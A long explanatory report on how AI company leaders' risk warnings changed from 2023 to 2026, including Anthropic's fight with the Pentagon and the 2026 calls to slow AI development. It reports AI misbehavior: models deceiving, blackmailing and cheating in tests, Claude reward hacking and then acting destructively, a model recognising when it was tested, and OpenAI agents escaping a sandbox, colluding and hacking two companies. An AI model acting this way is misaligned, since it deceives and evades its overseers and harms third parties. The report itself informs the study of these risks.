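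In the same interview, Amodei said that letting American companies sell chips to China might be Trump's "single most disastrous national security decision" of the term (Axios, 2025). He thus warned of catastrophe and framed AI as a race with China at the same event in Washington.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about AI's risks fairly consistently in other settings. He told Congress in 2023 that AI could help people make biological weapons within two to three years. At the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, he said that controlling AI models and making them reliable was "very difficult". The main exception is Anthropic's July 2025 report on energy, which left the warnings out.

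Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology" on January 26, 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought it was more valuable for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. A national security adviser would have to worry about five things:

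- what this "country of geniuses" wanted, and whether it could dominate the world;
- terrorists or other violent people using it to cause destruction;
- a government or company using it to seize power;
- mass unemployment and extreme concentration of wealth;
- side effects of very fast scientific and social change.

On the first danger, Amodei rejected the common view that AI models will do what their developers train them to do, so there is nothing to fear. He replied that models had already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests. He also rejected the common argument that, because power helps with almost any goal, training will inevitably make powerful models seek it. Amodei thought this mistook a neat theory for proof. The theory assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one goal, but Anthropic's researchers had found that models pick up many humanlike motives from the text they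 learn from.

Amodei's own argument was more modest. He said that training is unpredictable and produces many kinds of strange behavior, some of it persistent and some of it destructive. A very capable system that is hard to control could then threaten humanity, even if nobody can say beforehand exactly how. In one of his examples, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat on training tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated anyway and then began behaving destructively in other ways, apparently because it had come to treat itself as a "bad person". Changing the instructions to allow cheating solved the problem. Amodei also acknowledged that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes tell when it was being tested, which makes good behavior in tests less reassuring.

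In the essay, Amodei explained why he thought the public conversation had changed. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", and that their extreme demands made a backlash inevitable. By 2025 and 2026, he wrote, politicians were basing many decisions on AI's opportunities rather than its risks. He also described "the reluctance of tech companies to criticize the US government" and connected it to the money at stake in data centers. His account supports both the political and the commercial explanations, and he knows the other leaders well. But he was comparing his rivals unfavorably with his own company, which gave him a reason to describe events this way.

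Amodei claimed in a footnote that Anthropic had kept the same cautious position whether or not risk was a popular subject. This is mostly true of his beliefs but less true of his emphasis. He devoted his October 2024 essay to AI's benefits, then returned to the risks in 2026 with what he called "greater urgency".

Amodei's proposals were much milder than his warnings. He wanted laws that made companies more open about their safety work, with stricter rules later if stronger evidence of danger appeared. He thought stopping or substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. As in his earlier essays, he wanted to deny China chips and use part of the resulting lead to work on safety. He admitted that taking time for safety was in "genuine tension" with staying ahead.

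In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi objected that Amodei was presenting himself as the sensible man between two extremes and dismissing people who spoke more plainly. The objection has some merit, since Amodei accused some people who worry about AI of thinking in a "quasi-religious way". He agreed with them that AI might exterminate humanity, but rejected their certainty and many of their remedies.

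### Hassabis and Musk

Hassabis made nearly all of his warnings in interviews. In 2025 he said AGI was a "handful of years away" and compared AI to nuclear energy, which people can use for good or destruction. He also said he was encouraging the government security institutes to investigate whether models deceive people. He gave similar answers to several interviewers, so there is little sign he had stopped worrying, but it is hard to know how often he would have raised the subject himself.

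His company, Google DeepMind, did write about it in at least one document, the Frontier Safety Framework, which is its policy for dangerous models. The company updated the framework in February and September 2025 and added to the extreme risks it covers, including "rogue AI". Few people outside the field would read such a document.

Musk put the danger from AI at 10 to 20 percent in 2024 and at 20 percent in February 2025, so his estimate barely changed after he helped the winner of the 2024 election. His attitude seems to have changed more. In 2014 he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" and wanted regulators to oversee it. After xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, he said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that AI would turn out badly. The Future of Life Institute cites a November 2025 remark in which he predicted that AI, not humans, would be "in charge"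 in the long term.

These later remarks were as alarming as anything from 2023, but they included no demands on the government or xAI. A person can easily make such warnings while keeping a close relationship with the president.

### Altman and OpenAI's November post

Altman expressed worry about AI at TED in April 2025 and on Theo Von's podcast in July, but barely mentioned safety in his Senate testimony between the two. He is very unlikely to have stopped worrying in late April and started again by July, so the difference in audience is a better explanation than a change in belief.

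That autumn, OpenAI gave two audiences different accounts within ten days. On October 27, Chris Lehane sent the White House his letter about the "electron gap" with China, which did not mention the possibility of losing control of AI. On November 6, OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), which Altman shared on X, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Issues Warning on AI’s Acceleration From Inside the Fast Lane*. In it, OpenAI said that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and that safety research could help the world decide "whether the whole field should slow development" as AI systems came closer to improving themselves. "Obviously," it added, nobody should deploy a superintelligence without being able to align and control it.

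Lehane's letter was mainly about electricity, so he naturally concentrated on power plants. But he also asked for relief from state safety laws, and an official deciding on that request would have wanted to know how dangerous the company thought its future models might be.

OpenAI's November post was also less of a return to its 2023 position than its language suggests. OpenAI wrote that AI might develop like earlier technologies such as the printing press, in which case society would adapt and ordinary policy would work. It wanted "minimal additional regulatory burdens" for most uses of models at about the current level, and no "50-state patchwork". Alternatively, superintelligence could arrive faster than society could adapt. In that case, OpenAI wrote, people should not expect "typical regulation" to do much, and companies would probably need to work closely with the executive branches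 of several governments.

OpenAI thought new rules were mostly unnecessary if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, and that they mostly wouldn't work if it turned out to be an extraordinary one. It didn't ask for a binding safety law in either case. In May 2023 it had proposed international inspections for the most powerful systems. In November 2025 it repeated its warning but no longer asked for inspections, proposing instead that the leading companies agree on shared safety principles and ways to reduce racing among themselves. It still said that public institutions should hold developers to account, though "how we get there might have to differ from the past".

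### Comparing the companies

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison is the broadest attempt to judge how companies talk about extreme risks. These are its conclusions about the main American developers.

| Company | The company's own statements | Its leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regularly raise extreme risks | Regularly raise them |
| OpenAI | Sometimes raise them | Sometimes raise them, with Altman slightly more optimistic than before |
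| Google DeepMind | Rarely mention them | DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss them in interviews, Google's do not |
| Meta | Rarely address them | Rarely address them |
| xAI | Do not discuss them publicly | Musk has a record of raising them |

The Future of Life Institute based these conclusions on quotations from interviews, blog posts and testimony, and on who had signed the 2023 extinction statement. It did not count how often anyone warned, so "regularly" and "rarely" are its own judgments. Some of the quotations date from 2014 and 2015, which makes them poor evidence of what a leader was saying in 2025. Its dates are not always reliable, since it places one of Hassabis's strongest warnings in 2024 but links to a Guardian article from October 2023.

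The institute is also a campaign group. It called for a pause in 2023 and, in 2025, for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. It counts signing the 2025 petition in a company's favor, and gives the Chinese developer Z.ai credit because its chief executive signed. The campaign gives the institute a reason to praise executives who sound frightened, but most of the quotations are public, and the ranking agrees well with the rest of the record.

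Amodei, Hassabis and Musk kept warning about AI's risks after 2024. Altman stopped mainly in front of lawmakers, and elsewhere he became more hopeful while still acknowledging serious risks. Pichai is harder to classify. Four months after leaving loss of control out of his Paris speech, he told Fridman that he was optimistic about the "p(doom) scenarios" but that the underlying risk was high. This is a counterexample to the institute's claim that Google's leaders don't discuss such risks in interviews, though it is only one remark.

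Other leaders had not been warning of extinction, so if they said nothing about it in 2025, that was not a change. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that he worried more about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI" than about a system escaping control, and he put deception by AI among "longer-term theoretical risks". Yann LeCun, his chief AI scientist at the time, called fears of extinction "complete B.S." Obsolete also names two chief executives who avoided the subject. When a television interviewer asked Apple's Tim Cook about extinction in 2023, he called for regulation but didn't answer the question. Amazon's Andy Jassy wrote to shareholders in April 2024 about AI's benefits without mentioning extinction.

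### What came out in Musk's lawsuit

Public statements can't show what leaders believed in private, but Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI might have, because it put several of them under oath and made some of their private notes public. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and its main early funder, sued in 2024 and accused Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. The jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, whose lawyers argued that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

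Jurors at the OpenAI trial heard very little about extinction. Musk's lawyers had hired Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for his work on the risks of uncontrolled AI, as an expert witness. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, at OpenAI's request, barred him from discussing catastrophe or extinction. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told her, "We all could die," according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. She answered that it was ironic for Musk to be building a company in the same field.

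OpenAI had called these risks potentially catastrophic six months earlier. But any defense lawyer would try to keep frightening testimony from a jury, so the objection is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed.

Musk testified that he had long had "extreme concerns" about AI. He said AI could be smarter than any human as soon as the following year, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026). His testimony carries some weight because lying under oath is a crime, but his case depended on persuading jurors that he had founded OpenAI for the public good, so he had reason to say it anyway. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, implied that Musk's worries grew whenever somebody else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

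Brockman's private notes from 2017 are more useful because he wrote them long before the lawsuit. That September, he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He told the court that OpenAI's mission had always been his first goal. The note shows that he also wanted to become very rich, which supports the commercial explanation for how OpenAI developed. It doesn't show whether he thought AI was dangerous, since someone can fear a technology and still hope to get rich from it.

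Altman testified about a different danger, saying that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", according to LatestLY's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Testifies in High-stakes Court Bout with Elon Musk*. He recalled a "hair-raising" moment in 2017 when Musk, asked what would happen to his control of the company if he died, suggested passing it to his children. This is evidence that Altman worried about who would control AGI, but it doesn't show whether he also feared that nobody could control it.

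Altman's credibility was an issue at the trial. Molo began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so" (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, 2026). If she is right, her testimony is a reason to be cautious about relying on Altman's warnings and reassurances about safety.

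*Obsolete* assumes that what the founders of these companies said a decade ago was close to what they believed at the time. If that is right, Altman's 2015 warnings are better evidence of real fear than his testimony is, but they don't show how much of that fear he still had ten years later.

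## What continued warnings cost Anthropic

Holding back warnings to please a government makes sense only if giving them would hurt the company. Anthropic is the best test of how much warnings hurt, because Amodei and his colleagues kept warning of catastrophe while dealing with the same officials as OpenAI and Google. But Anthropic also supported state safety laws, criticized chip sales to China and refused some of the Pentagon's contract terms, so its troubles can't all be a result of its warnings.

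### Clark's essay and Sacks's charge

On October 13, 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said he was "deeply afraid". He recalled an AI agent from 2016 that played a boat-racing game by driving in circles, repeatedly setting its boat on fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. He thought language models still had the same problem of pursuing a goal that only resembles what people want. He also worried that Anthropic's newest model sometimes seemed aware that it was a tool, and that AI was starting to write parts of its successors.

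His requests were mild by comparison. He wanted the public to force AI companies to share data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems.

The next day David Sacks, the White House AI czar, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

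Sacks's charge is a weak description of SB 53, the California law Anthropic had just supported, because the law exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million, so startups would escape it. Sacks could have cited Clark's remark in the essay that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". That does sound like strategy, but someone who sincerely expected a crisis would also plan for one. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark and Amodei weren't faking their fears.

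### Was Amodei's reply an adaptation?

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) also emphasized common ground with the administration in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He strongly agreed with Vice President Vance that the country should maximize AI's good uses and minimize its harmful ones. He mentioned Anthropic's praise for Trump's AI Action Plan, its Pentagon agreement, its offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, and his own conversation with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania. He also cited a conservative think tank's finding that Claude was less politically biased than most rival models.

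He did not mention extinction, loss of control or biological weapons in the October statement. Eight months earlier, in his statement on the Paris summit, he had discussed loss of control and models that deceive their users. He had adapted what he emphasized, but he was also answering complaints about Anthropic's politics, and a long discussion of catastrophe would have been out of place.

Amodei changed his emphasis but kept asking for the same policies, whereas Altman had changed both by May 2025. Amodei defended SB 53 and repeated his opposition to the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. He also used the China argument against the administration, writing that the real risk to American leadership was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips they can't make themselves".

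In December 2025, Amodei met administration officials and senators in Washington and stressed "the importance of America and its democratic allies winning the AI race" (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). But in January 2026 he compared the administration's decision to allow exports of advanced Nvidia chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", a remark that the journalist Derek Thompson put to Clark in an interview. Amodei also published his long essay on the dangers of AI that month.

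The quarrel had done Anthropic very little harm by October 2025. The company had faced insults and lost access, but it still had its Pentagon agreement. Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic and noted that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. He said the company had made itself look like "a foe of the Trump administration". Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) observed that Amodei had publicly supported Kamala Harris and stayed away from White House technology events, leaving those to rivals such as OpenAI.

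### The uses Anthropic refused

The US military had used Claude since 2024, at first through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked for the right to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for Congress by Harris and Cho, quotes the company's reasons. Anthropic did not think current models were "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons", and it considered such surveillance "a violation of fundamental rights".

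The first refusal made a claim about how well current software works, and the second was about civil liberties, so neither was a warning about extinction.

The talks failed, and on February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, and he made the designation formal on March 3. The government normally reserves that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. According to a federal court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ban on agencies using Anthropic's products was permanent, and defense contractors could do no business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

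Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later described a wider disagreement. He told CNBC in November 2026 that Anthropic's terms also ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a reposted news article. Anthropic's general usage policy does ban designing weapons, which gives his claim about weapons development some support. But Amodei said in February that defense agencies were already using Claude to plan operations, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim about battlefield management.

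### Two cases, two results

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defense procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Injunction for Anthropic, March 26 | Request to suspend the designation refused, April 8 |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the government by two votes to one, September 25 |
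| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government violate free speech? | Yes | No |

In California, Judge Rita Lin wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, and that the measures looked "designed to punish Anthropic" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). She relied on the department's own records, which listed Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation (Washington Examiner, *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*). In August she found the evidence for the government's actions "slim". Her final order permanently blocked the measures she had reviewed but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

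The appeals court in Washington did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without malice. The court held that the 2018 law required only a reasonable finding of risk, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", as reported in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

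Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court seems not to have decided by early December. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, although Anthropic's victory in California still counts against the broader ban.

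### The government's case

The administration said the dispute was about who commands the military. In its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the California court summarized the department's position that the military, "not a private company", should judge which tasks AI can safely do for it. Congress and the courts already limit what soldiers may do, and voters can replace the officials who give the orders but not Anthropic's managers.

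There was also a practical worry that a model could decline to help halfway through a military operation. If commanders were relying on it to find targets or translate intercepted messages, people could die before anyone found a substitute. According to Steptoe, the government cited an agency where Claude wouldn't answer some of the researchers' questions, and a possible operation that Anthropic had said its terms did not allow. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank allied with Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of what it sells.

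This is a good argument for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which Judge Lin agreed it could do, but a much weaker one for forbidding an aircraft parts maker from using Claude in its accounts department.

The evidence also had gaps. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had fixed the problems with refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after deployment. The majority decided it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. In October, 17 former national security officials told the full court that Hegseth had announced his decision before completing the review the law required, which they called "the hallmark of pretext" (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).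 They weren't disinterested, since they included senior Democrats such as Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, but Hegseth did announce the designation four days before he formally made it. The military also reportedly kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had failed, which seems very unlikely if it thought the model would probably fail in combat.

### What the government punished

The contract dispute is the clearest trigger. The appeals court's April order called a refusal by Anthropic "the impetus for the determination", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). But contract terms can't be the whole explanation, because the Pentagon did not blacklist OpenAI, whose contracts contain similar limits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military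 Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two companies' contracts may have differed in important details, such as who decides whether a use breaks the rules. The other obvious difference is that Anthropic argued with the Pentagon in public, which the department cited as a reason in its own records.

Officials' insults suggest that politics made the punishment harsher. Trump called the company's staff "leftwing nut jobs" when his administration blacklisted it, and in April Hegseth called Amodei "an ideological lunatic", according to Fortune (2026). Two days after Trump's order, Sacks reminded his followers that some of Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic (MRC Free Speech America (2026)). He had earlier blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members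 have funded much AI safety research (Fortune (2025)). These remarks make it likelier that officials saw a refusal over contract terms as an act of opposition, though they don't show that Anthropic would have escaped punishment if Amodei had voted for Trump.

Anthropic's support for state laws and chip controls annoyed Sacks, but it's hard to find a formal penalty that resulted. OpenAI also welcomed New York's RAISE Act, and Republican senators such as Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley shared Amodei's view of chip sales.

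The case that the government punished talk of catastrophe is even weaker. Musk gave such warnings while working closely with Trump. By spring 2026, some officials were also taking dangerous capabilities more seriously. Platformer's column *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* says a new frontier model had made them reconsider, though its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Michael called Anthropic's Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could find security flaws so well. The Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two Anthropic models for 18 days in June, which may have reflected similar worries rather than the quarrel.

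The warnings did, however, give the government's side material to use. Clark had called AI mysterious and unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao, who voted against Anthropic, called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reported that in November a Trump-aligned think tank urged the full court to leave the ruling alone, citing Anthropic's statements about the threats frontier models pose. A company that tells everyone its product is hard to control should expect military officials to repeat it. But every rival's model is also hard to control, and the Pentagon was willing to buy those.

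### The losses and the growth

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. That was about 1.4 percent of Anthropic's revenue in October 2025, when revenue was running at $7 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, revenue was running at about $68 billion a year, and the same $100 million would have been about 0.15 percent of it.

The indirect losses were probably much larger. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in missed business and damaged its reputation, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that draws on Reuters and Al Jazeera. No court has confirmed that figure, and Anthropic has an incentive to describe the loss as large because it is suing over it. If the loss were $5 billion a year, it would be about 7 percent of revenue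 at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic also missed out on the agreements the Pentagon made in May 2026 with xAI, Google and six other companies for use on classified systems. Those agreements could lead to larger contracts later.

Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute, so its fast growth doesn't prove that the dispute was harmless. Harris and Cho describe caution among contractors but also a surge in public use of Claude, which was some compensation for the company.

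The share price isn't a clean measure either. Investors paid $83 a share in November although they knew about the designation. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading. The next morning, when Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, they were trading at around $87.63. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, complained that it was "maybe not the day to be on CNBC". But the price had fallen from $111.50 at the opening before Michael spoke, so he can't have caused the whole decline.

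Anthropic suffered serious political damage and commercial losses it could afford, partly because most of its customers were businesses that didn't need the Pentagon's approval. A company with slower growth or more government customers might have found the same treatment harder to survive.

### What OpenAI and Google could have inferred

Anthropic had suffered no consequences for its warnings by early 2025, so its experience can't explain why OpenAI and Google kept quiet then. Amodei warned about loss of control that February and opposed the moratorium on state laws in June. In July the Pentagon still gave Anthropic an agreement with the same maximum value as OpenAI's and Google's, so a rival watching that summer would have concluded that warnings did a company little harm.

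If Altman left safety out of his Senate statement in May because he feared punishment, he was guessing that punishment would follow. The guess was reasonable, given what Vance and Cruz had said about safety that spring and that OpenAI wanted federal help with Stargate. A company can also lose invitations and goodwill without anyone announcing a penalty. But the evidence that leaders changed their message for political reasons would then depend on what they expected, which is harder to check than what officials did.

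By March 2026 rivals had much better evidence, though it was mainly about contract disputes rather than warnings. They had seen that a public fight with the Pentagon over contract terms could bring a ban reaching far beyond the contract. The former officials warned the appeals court that other developers might now drop their safeguards, writing that no company could promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". Anthropic agreed, and asked for the rehearing partly on the ground that American companies would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Some OpenAI employees had backed Anthropic's request to suspend the designation, according to the list of supporters in the opening brief by Anthropic (2026).

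OpenAI kept its limits in its contracts and supported legislation on the riskiest uses. This suggests its leaders thought the danger was in defying the Pentagon publicly, and that a company could still have limits if it negotiated them quietly.

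## Why warnings returned in 2026 while the White House rejected them

Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon gave other AI companies a good reason not to argue with the Trump administration in 2026. But Altman began talking openly about slowing AI development that July, and by mid-September he, Amodei, Musk and leaders at Google had all said the field was moving too fast. Trump called the danger a hoax. The theory that these leaders went quiet in 2025 to please his government would also have to explain why they spoke up while it was still hostile.

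### From a hacked company to a call for a slowdown

On April 7, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws in common software that people had missed for almost 20 years, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to ask for a coordinated way to slow or temporarily pause AI development. Quartz (2026) reported that Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who runs Anthropic's research arm, wrote that AI might soon design its own successors without human involvement, which they called "full recursive self-improvement".

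On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

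Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". On July 29 he told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had talked to White House officials about the "need" to slow AI as models became more capable.

The day before, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had warned in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" of "a real risk" that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it (reprinted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wrote that society might need more time, but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They did not ask for a stop or pause (The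 Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

The warnings became blunter in September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". Two days later, researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, supported him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules the same week.

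On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of misaligned agents could behave. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors already work this way. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
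2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reported that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI all agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and supported access for independent evaluators, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Musk posted "Dario is right".

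### The White House's answer

Trump first responded on September 13 from his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The next day he wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China, and said his administration had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*.

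Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already given the administration's main argument on September 8. "We can't pause," he said, because "the Chinese won't pause."

Other governments gave the proposed slowdown little support. Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy, and European governments said halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

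Two weeks after his "hoax" posts, Trump accepted a small part of what the companies wanted. On September 29, he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'* reports that "Super Intelligence" was Trump's new name for artificial intelligence, and that an executive order requires federal agencies to use it. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but courts cannot enforce it.

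Amodei later wrote that the accord called for steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. The accord also resembles the voluntary testing in Trump's 2025 Action Plan. The administration was willing to let companies check themselves more carefully but still rejected a slowdown.

### How the new warnings differed from those of 2023

On November 30, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, both companies published longer proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggested five principles for a federal law. A few hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, writing that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (The Business Times, *'Beyond our control'*).

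| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Mostly predictions about future systems | Agents that hacked companies, and AI that writes most of Anthropic's code |
| Action proposed | Licensing, international inspections, perhaps a cap on yearly progress | Embedded evaluators, legal power to block training, waiting periods, agreed capability limits |
| Cost accepted | Little beyond a willingness to accept future rules | Pauses in training, a shelved release and a delayed share offering |
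| China | Not named in OpenAI's proposal | Safety talks combined with tighter chip controls |

The evidence available to researchers improved the most. Amodei wrote that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because models couldn't yet act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought current models could teach researchers a great deal, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His view of 2023 explains why he signed the extinction statement but not the call for a pause two months earlier. His new view contradicts his January 2026 claim that substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable".

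The two companies' proposals differ over who would decide. Amodei wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to test models and be able to block their training, internal use or release. Companies could not use a much more capable model to help build its successor for 60 to 90 days, except for safety work, so that people could study it first. His rules would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

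Altman and Brockman proposed that the companies agree on capability thresholds and show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Lower is better, and a model that typically gives the correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Pachocki admitted that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The essay leaves out where the first threshold would be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that ignored it. In May 2023, by contrast, OpenAI had proposed an international authority with inspectors.

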